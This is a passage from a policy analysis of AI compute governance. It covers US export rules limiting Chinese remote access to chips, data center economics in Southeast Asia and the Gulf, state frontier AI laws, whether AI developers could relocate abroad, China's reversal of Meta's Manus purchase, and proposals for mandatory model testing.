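BIS also began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The commerce secretary can add other countries. The licences are meant to curb smuggling by letting officials examine the buyer before the chips leave. They matter more because the same rule repealed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement.

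Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore receive chips in Singapore without a license, while a Singaporean rival must apply for one. Garekar calls this a two-tier system that favors the large American cloud companies. BIS has a reason for the distinction, because American authorities can obtain an American parent's records more easily than a foreign firm's. Amazon still cannot serve Chinese customers freely, because the 12 million TPP limit also applies to American-owned data centers abroad.

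BIS threatened governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences or lower its status in the export control system. Singapore's trade with the United States is worth far more than its data centers, so the threat gives its government a reason to police an American rule that its own courts would not enforce.

### Complaints about the rule, and the hosts' answers

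John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy". American policy is less strict than that, since BIS can still license H200 sales to China itself.

The choice of countries is harder to defend than the concern about renting. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion. BIS also did not show how much new licences would achieve beyond better enforcement of the old controls. The public record offers some support for listing Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, where officials have investigated Megaspeed, but little for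 listing Brazil. A list also gives smugglers a reason to use countries not on it, such as India, which the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement would have covered.

The drafting also drew criticism. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule he had seen that BIS had not written. The rule took effect without advance public comment, although companies can comment until January 19, 2027. It follows an executive order in replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so searching the text for "AI" will turn up little. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add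 up linked sites.

Bureaucracy Times doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. Until recently the bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad. They could hardly inspect every data center, so enforcement will rely on suppliers' files and on the fear of losing access to chips. The Megaspeed investigation shows how slow enforcement can be. Officials opened it in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, by which time it had bought many of its chips.

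Singapore's government said it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and asking Washington how Singaporean firms could get "trusted access" to chips. It added that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Malaysia had acted before the rule, and since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips, with 30 days' notice to the authorities. Its November statement about Megaspeed addressed such re-exports but not the renting of chips that stay in Johor.

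Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country did not want to become a hub for moving chips to China and would scrutinize data centers more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule's effect on investment. Garekar warned that the rule could end the region's data center boom and work against American efforts to win Southeast Asia over to American technology. Whether this happens depends partly on how many planned data centers depended on Chinese tenants and how quickly BIS issues licences to everyone else.

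### A rule that follows the parent company

A Chinese developer used to get access to better chips by moving its training from Shanghai to Johor. Under the November rule, it needs a licence for a large cluster in either place, and moving to Thailand or Norway would not help, because BIS looks at the customer's ultimate parent instead of the data center's location. To avoid the requirement, the developer would have to move its headquarters and ownership, which is much harder than renting servers in another country.

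But the same method means that the rule does not depend on how safe a developer's models are. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly would need a licence to rent 751 H100s, while a Singaporean developer with no Chinese connection could rent 10,000 without answering any questions about its models.

A data center would be a better place for a safety requirement than a lithography machine or a foundry. Its operator knows which customer is using the chips, how many and for how long. From a rental record of 5,000 H100s for 60 days, it could calculate the most training the customer could have done:

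5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The operator could then ask whether the customer had trained a model that large and, if so, who had tested it. It could also suspend one customer without interrupting the others. The November rule already requires suppliers and data centers to find out whether a customer is training a model for someone else, and a question about testing could easily be added to that file. But the records would not prove what the customer did with the chips, and a customer could split a training run among several operators.

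Singapore could impose such a condition itself when it next allocates electricity to data centers, as it already considers energy efficiency. But operators responded to its last restriction by building in Johor, and they could do so again. An American condition on the chips would apply in both Singapore and Johor.

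## Data centers in the Gulf, and what decides where data centers are built

Data center operators moved from Singapore to Johor because Singapore had little electricity left. The Gulf states compete for the same business by offering plentiful energy and fast construction. In July 2026 the United States let the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a short list of companies there, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The American terms for the UAE have covered investment, ownership, security and Chinese access, but never model testing.

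### What a year's delay costs

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argue for a coalition of democracies. As part of that case, they built a financial model of what attracts data centers to a country. They estimated the twelve-year costs and earnings of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it were built in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom or the United States.

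They assumed that a chip rents for $10 an hour at first, works 70 percent of the time and needs replacing after four years. At full capacity the data center would earn nearly $200 million a month, which corresponds to about 39,000 chips:

39,000 × $10 × 730 hours × 0.7 ≈ $200 million

Over its life, the American version is worth roughly $10 billion. Each year of delay reduces that by about $550 million, mainly because the money arrives later. The researchers discount future income by about 6 percent a year, which is roughly what large technology companies pay for capital:

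$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million

A frontier developer would probably lose more, because a rival could win its customers in the meantime. The researchers describe this danger, but a discount rate does not account for it.

| Change affecting the American data center | Loss in value over its life |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
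| States end their usual tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| Cooling in a hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

Electricity prices matter less than many governments assume, because power accounts for less than 5 percent of revenue in the basic version of the model. Cheap land and labor also save little. Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the upfront cost, and it sells for similar prices everywhere.

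Countries differ much more in how fast they build. A typical project takes about 22 months from announcement to the first working chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE therefore ranks first, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place, and building nine months faster would put it first.

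The ranking is less certain than it looks. The estimate of American building time draws on 20 projects and other research, but the researchers had only a few comparable projects for other countries and have moderate to low confidence in those results. They also assume that a chip earns the same everywhere, although they found rental prices 23 percent higher in South Korea. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds 8.5 percent to the data center's value, more than double the UAE's 3.5 percent lead over the United States.

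A 100-megawatt data center is also too small to train the strongest models. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had more than 200 megawatts of AI computing capacity by December 2025. But it is large enough to matter to a regulator. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling:

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71,000 H100s

10²⁶ ÷ (71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days

A developer using the whole site could cross California's FLOP threshold in six weeks.

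### A safety inspection before opening

Suppose a government requires inspectors to approve every large data center before it opens, checking how the operator protects model weights and whether it keeps reliable records of who uses the chips. If the inspectors arrive when the building is finished and take three months, the delay costs the owner about $178 million, or $2 million a day. This estimate is approximate because the model discounts by calendar year, which is less exact for short delays. Discounting by month gives about $145 million.

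If inspectors work alongside the builders, the data center opens on time. Twenty inspectors at $300,000 a year would cost $12 million over two years, the same as six days of delay. Late inspection would widen the UAE's lead over the United States from 3.5 percent to more than 5 percent, while inspection during construction would barely change it.

A government can therefore impose demanding requirements on a data center without driving it abroad, provided the checks do not delay its opening. In Indiana, officials handled construction and air quality permits in parallel for a large data center that Amazon built for Anthropic, and nearly 500 megawatts came online within eighteen months. Large sites also open in stages, so inspectors could approve the first hall while builders finish the others. A legal deadline would keep inspections from running long.

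Governments could also offer faster reviews in exchange for safety commitments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest them for projects that use clean energy or pay for grid improvements, and a government could add a commitment to independent model testing to that list. A developer that opened a year earlier would gain about $550 million, so it could spend $100 million on tests and still be about $450 million ahead.

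Such an inspection covers the building, not the models developers later train there, but the same reasoning about time applies to tests of those models. A developer may lose little time if it gives testers intermediate versions during training, but a test that starts only when training ends delays the release.

### Electricity as a chokepoint

Electricity is not a chokepoint, because almost every country generates it. But no country can add large amounts of generating capacity quickly, so a government can still delay projects on its own territory.

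Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new American power sources waited an average of five years for a grid connection in 2023, whereas the average wait from 2000 to 2007 was under two years. Large transformers, which change voltage, now take more than two years to arrive in North America, up from one before the pandemic. British electricity providers have waited ten years or more to add power to the grid. Texas connects projects in two to three years because it lets generators start before every grid upgrade is complete and limits their output when lines are full.

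Some operators avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. This can save a year or more, which helps explain the short American building times. The researchers estimate that an American site takes 18 months to build if it has its own generators and 30 months if it waits for the grid.

Large gas turbines are closer to a chokepoint than electricity is. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Power of Japan make most of them, and GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. The three countries' governments could in theory attach a safety requirement to each sale. But turbines also power homes and hospitals, and a data center could use smaller engines, solar panels or fuel cells instead.

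A utility has more practical leverage, because it can disconnect one data center without harming the others. It also knows how much power the site uses, although it cannot tell a training run from other heavy use of the chips. The threat of disconnection would be weaker against an operator with its own generators, unless the government also controlled the generator permits.

No single region could supply all the power that AI is likely to need. Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Running constantly, they would consume:

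100 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 880 terawatt-hours a year

All the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China.

### The Emirati campus and the terms for its chips

The UAE builds data centers quickly, partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, which the state-backed AI company G42 is building. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and other American companies. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

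Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the developer had completed two buildings with a capacity of 200 megawatts by December 8, 2026, about 19 months after the announcement. That is in line with Carnegie's estimate of 22 months to the first working chips, though the finished buildings may not have working chips yet.

The chips took longer to arrange. Under the May 2025 agreement, the UAE could reportedly import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. If all of them were Nvidia B200s, their combined score would be:

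500,000 × 36,000 = 18 billion TPP a year

That is more than 20 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters license to the country over three years. In return, Washington expected the UAE to match investment dollar for dollar. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only data centers run by approved American operators could use the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

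The first licences, in October 2025, went to American customers such as Oracle. A month later the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. G42 said it would run the chips under its own compliance system, which it developed under the department's guidelines.

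BIS replaced most of this licensing in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three groups that can now receive advanced chips without a licence:

| Recipient | Limits on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Expires on April 6, 2027 |
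| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the list. The commerce secretary must decide on requests to join the list within 30 days, considering the applicant's record of following export rules. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by April 2027, they must apply again. Unlike most jurisdiction shoppers, G42 has a reason to come under American law, because it wants to keep its chips.

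BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its own export controls. An American export control officer also works in the UAE.

Two of the researchers behind the Carnegie model are among the critics. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026), which they co-wrote, argues that Washington received little in return. It also notes that the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

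Their most important objection is that BIS had written its security conditions and its limits on Chinese remote access into the licences, so neither bound the approved recipients once they no longer needed licences. The November rule on remote access should have restored the limit on large Chinese customers, but not the security conditions.

None of the published terms requires a developer to test a model before training or releasing it. BIS could require this of companies on the approved list, which already includes several frontier developers, and remove any that didn't comply. But a removed company could still train the same model in Texas, as it could have under the Diffusion Rule.

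The Emirati government could impose tests itself, since it controls the site's power supply and has influence over G42. But it has little reason to if the tests slow construction, because speed is one of its main advantages over the United States.

### Iranian strikes on data centers

In early March 2026, Iran struck two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain while retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. A month later, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target in a video, with a map showing it beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed (Stan 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July.

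The Carnegie ranking does not include the war, but the researchers calculated its effect in two scenarios. If the war delayed construction by six months, raised construction costs (excluding computing equipment) by 10 percent and added a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment, the UAE would fall 1.7 percent behind the United States. If the delay were a year and both added costs were twice as large, the UAE would drop to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind.

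Even those scenarios may be too favorable to the UAE. The researchers cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose to 5 percent of the amount covered. If insurers kept charging that much every year, insurance would cost five times what the worse scenario assumes.

In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for a single campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to Stan, planners now favor smaller sites across the country, some of them underground, with air defenses. They may put the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan.

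These defenses would make safety rules harder to enforce. An underground site would hide much of what satellites can photograph at an ordinary data center. Inspectors would also have more places to visit, and the Emirati military would have a reason to keep them out of some.

The war has not stopped investment. An adviser to data center operators in the region said that local investors were undeterred and international investors divided, according to The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026). The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* counts eight to ten gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

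### Saudi Arabia's offer of foreign law

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would let foreign law apply inside data centers on Saudi territory, and invited comments until mid-May. The arrangement would resemble an embassy. Estonia made the first such arrangement in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep its government data there under Estonian control, as Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains.

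The draft described three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use. A company would run an extended hub under an agreement with the foreign government whose law applied there. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government had approved.

The Saudi government has not enacted the draft law, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, a July 2026 overview of new Saudi AI policies, does not include it.

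The offer would add little for a developer trying to avoid safety requirements, because Saudi Arabia has no AI law and its recent framework for managing AI risks is not binding. The draft mentions AI only in its title, according to O'Connell in *KSA*, and its main purpose is to reassure foreign governments and companies about who can access their data. The draft could even bring stricter rules into Saudi Arabia if a hub operated under the law of a country that required model tests. The danger would come from a government with weak rules that let any developer willing to pay operate under its law.

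The draft would not exempt anyone from American chip rules either, because BIS decides who may receive the chips and a Saudi law cannot bind it. Some analysts expected embassy status to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted chips, Computer Weekly reported in 2025, but the country also lacks the UAE's new exemptions.

### When stricter laws attract data centers

Some strict laws attract data centers by making it harder to serve local customers from abroad, although Saudi Arabia's draft assumes that operators prefer a choice of law. For example, many countries restrict sending personal data abroad, and companies can comply by processing it in local data centers. The Carnegie model leaves out this effect because it assumes equal revenue in every country.

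Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested whether these restrictions affect where data centers are built, using data on 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They counted new data centers in a commercial property database and had a language model grade each country's law from 0 (no restrictions) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). A human reviewer independently graded 20 of the laws and agreed with the model on all of them. By 2024, 71 countries had reached level 4, the level of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They compared data center openings before and after each country reached that level with openings in countries that had not yet reached it.

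On average, countries gained about two-thirds of a data center a year after tightening their laws, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The result was clearer for countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers and so tend to handle more personal data. They gained about 1.3 data centers a year, an increase of one third.

The researchers found no such rise in cryptocurrency mining sites, which handle no personal data, so a general push to attract data centers probably does not explain the result. The result is still somewhat fragile. It lost statistical significance when they corrected for testing several groups of countries, but regained it when they also limited the influence of extreme values.

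Their theoretical model explains how a country can gain data centers while its companies use less computing power. Suppose computing costs $1.00 per unit abroad and $1.20 at home, and a new law forces companies to do 40 percent of it at home. The average price becomes:

$1.00 + 0.4 × ($1.20 − $1.00) = $1.08

If companies respond to the higher price by cutting their use from 100 units to 86, they buy about 34 units at home, up from none.

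Safety requirements alone would not have this effect, because a developer can test a model in one country and run it in another. A government could create the effect by requiring that models serving its residents run in data centers on its territory. It could then inspect those data centers, and operators would have a reason to stay, but its residents would pay more for AI and developers could still train the models in Abu Dhabi.

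## Whether AI developers can leave their home country: American laboratories and Manus

A developer that trains its models in Abu Dhabi is still an American company if its headquarters, staff and bank accounts are in California. To escape American law, it would have to move those as well. Most frontier developers outside China are American, so the strictness of the rules they face depends partly on whether anyone would believe a threat to leave. The start-up Manus did leave its home country, moving from China to Singapore before Meta bought it, but in 2026 the Chinese government made Meta give it up.

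### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also give the state government summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and may not punish employees who report dangers.

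New York legislators passed a harsher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the fines by 90 percent.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
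|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| FLOP threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main publications | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

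Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet or lets officials block a release. Each company writes its own framework, and California can fine it for violating that framework. For a model that earns $40 million a month, a $1 million fine equals 18 hours of revenue, so no company would move abroad to avoid it.

Moving to another state would not help much either. The definition of a frontier developer in California's SB 53 does not depend on where the company is, and New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A developer in Texas would have to give up customers in both states to be sure of avoiding both laws.

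Massachusetts may go further and require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed such a provision in July, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, but the House version lacks it. The two chambers have until January 5 to agree.

### Federal attempts to override the states

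President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge these laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

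Congress has the power to override state AI laws but has not used it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

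After Democrats won control of the House in November, Trahan rewrote the bill as a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI by December 4, none of which would override stronger state laws.

### The case that developers cannot leave

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that a company would remain exposed to American pressure if it moved its headquarters to London but still rented computers from Amazon, because Washington could order Amazon to cut it off. To escape that pressure, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

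The chips are the easiest of these to stop. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it, and the president can tighten export controls without asking Congress. Smuggling would not work at this scale, because moving a million chips in batches of 2,000 would take a frontier developer 500 shipments while officials watched its data centers.

The president could block the transfer of money and model weights under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president may freeze assets and forbid transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Moving a company abroad almost always involves such transactions. Violators can go to prison, as can employees of banks and shipping companies who knowingly help them.

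A company might instead abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier. The company would need new chips, and Washington could threaten to cut off American equipment and software to any chipmaker that supplied it, as it did to keep TSMC from supplying Huawei. Most large international banks would also refuse its business to protect their own access to the United States. Its staff would remember a lot, but probably not enough to catch up with the companies that stayed.

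Redwood Research concludes that developers cannot use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation. It adds that a president could more easily stop a company from leaving than nationalize it, because seizing private property requires Congress's consent.

### Where the argument is weaker

Weights are the hardest of these assets to hold. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits:

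8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 8,000 seconds

An employee could copy the model's weights over a one-gigabit office connection in a little over two hours. The law is also less clear for weights than for chips. The emergency powers law exempts "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that weights are information. The exemption generally does not protect items under national security export controls, but BIS dropped its control on model weights along with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could restore it, though perhaps not before a copy had left the country. The company would still need chips to run the model.

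The argument also depends on a president who wants to act, because the executive branch holds all these powers. If Congress or California passed a safety law that the president opposed, he might not be eager to stop a company from leaving the country to avoid it. Redwood Research expects any president to act anyway, because the public would react as if the arms maker Lockheed Martin had announced a move to Canada. This reasoning is convincing if a company leaves suddenly, but less so if it leaves slowly.

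Suppose a developer has a million chips, all in the United States, and doubles its total every year. If it puts 60 percent of the new chips abroad, then after three years it has:

Total: 8 million chips

Abroad: 0.6 × 7 million = 4.2 million chips, or 53 percent

An American laboratory that kept adding new chips abroad would eventually have more than half of its computing power there without moving an existing chip. Each shipment would look like ordinary expansion. Redwood Research expects the government to resist this too, and cites the Diffusion Rule's requirement that approved American companies keep at least half their computing power at home. That requirement ended with the rule, and the July exemption for the UAE makes expansion there easier.

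The developer in this example would still have an American headquarters, so federal law would bind it. But it would have less to lose if it later threatened to leave. A government that wanted to keep its leverage would have to limit the foreign share before anyone mentioned leaving.

People can also leave one at a time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started an AI company, AMI Labs, in Paris. No American law prevented this, but LeCun had to raise money and find chips from scratch.

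### Threats to leave and what came of them

Redwood Research writes that AI companies have tried to fight regulation by threatening to relocate, but it gives no examples. The best-known episodes involved leaving a state or a market, not moving a frontier developer out of the United States.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would cover any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He said it singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them, so it is hard to say how much Kwon's warning mattered.

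A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was examining the company's plan to restructure its for-profit arm. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. Bonta let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after obtaining concessions, including a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

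Elon Musk did carry out a threat to move. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas in protest at a California law on schools and gender identity, and both did. The companies kept their American customers, banks and suppliers, but a company moving abroad could not count on keeping them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

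Companies have gained more by staying and fighting rules than by leaving, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Even a company that can never leave can weaken the rules it will face. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The cut in New York's fines followed months of industry lobbying. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

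### How China undid the sale of Manus

Butterfly Effect started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Two months later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms.

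Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials began investigating soon after the announcement, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), though Meta maintained the deal was lawful. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds.

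Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On August 11 Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had created since the day of the sale (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal after Beijing*). The founders are back in control, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that the ownership was still unsettled and that the Chinese internet company Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

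China managed this without a chokepoint in chips. Manus needed few chips of its own because it relied on models that other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude. Beijing had power over the deal between Manus, a Singaporean company, and Meta, an American one, because Manus's founders could not leave China and Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based there.

The order came after the company had already left, which supports Redwood Research's view that a determined government can reach a departing company. But China did not stop Manus from moving to Singapore in 2025, and the company is still based there. Beijing acted only when an American rival bought the technology and the team. Washington might likewise tolerate a developer's growing presence in London or Abu Dhabi until something more alarming happened.

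An American president would have more power over a frontier developer's chips than China had over Manus's. The president would have less power than China had over the company's founders, because American courts would probably not let officials keep executives in the country just to review a sale.

The Chinese order controlled who could own Manus and was unrelated to how the company tested or secured its agent. A government could in principle use the same powers to enforce a safety requirement.

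### What a government could require of developers that cannot leave

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined much stricter rules than those in California or New York. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which would have to follow them. His proposed federal law would apply to companies at or near the frontier and has five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or begin using it internally, as well as before release.
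- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
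- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go further without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait shows how much an immobile industry would have to accept. If a developer finished a stronger model every 180 days, it would be unable to use its newest model for this research for a third to half of the time. Moving abroad would still be a poor way to avoid that. By Carnegie's estimate, building a data center takes about 22 months even in the UAE:

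22 months ≈ 660 days

660 ÷ 90 ≈ 7 waits

A developer that had to build its own data centers there would need to avoid seven waits, or more than three years of new models, to make up for the construction time. It would also need the U.S. government's permission to get the chips.

Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a wait of 14 days. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants a law because a company that slows down alone can lose its place to a rival, and he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

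David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argued that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.5 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $500 million.

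Sacks was especially worried about the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Amodei's plan would exempt them if it applied only to models near the frontier, so the strength of the objection depends on where Congress set the threshold and whether officials later changed it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anyone can download and modify. A wide exemption would not address that risk.

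Sacks's objection holds even if no existing developer can leave, because it concerns companies that do not exist yet. A founder with ten employees and no data center can choose a country while there is little to lose. Manus moved to Singapore within a few months. Under strict rules, Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore probably stay in the United States, but some of their future competitors might choose another country. A revenue threshold like California's reduces the incentive to go elsewhere, since a start-up would have few obligations until it had grown large.

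Companies that stay could also look for lenient inspectors. An earlier Anthropic framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for independent evaluators. The Decoder reported that Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to prevent what it called "evaluator shopping".

Congress is already considering some of these powers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the commerce secretary block dangerous releases and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The White House has separately given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside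 safety auditors.

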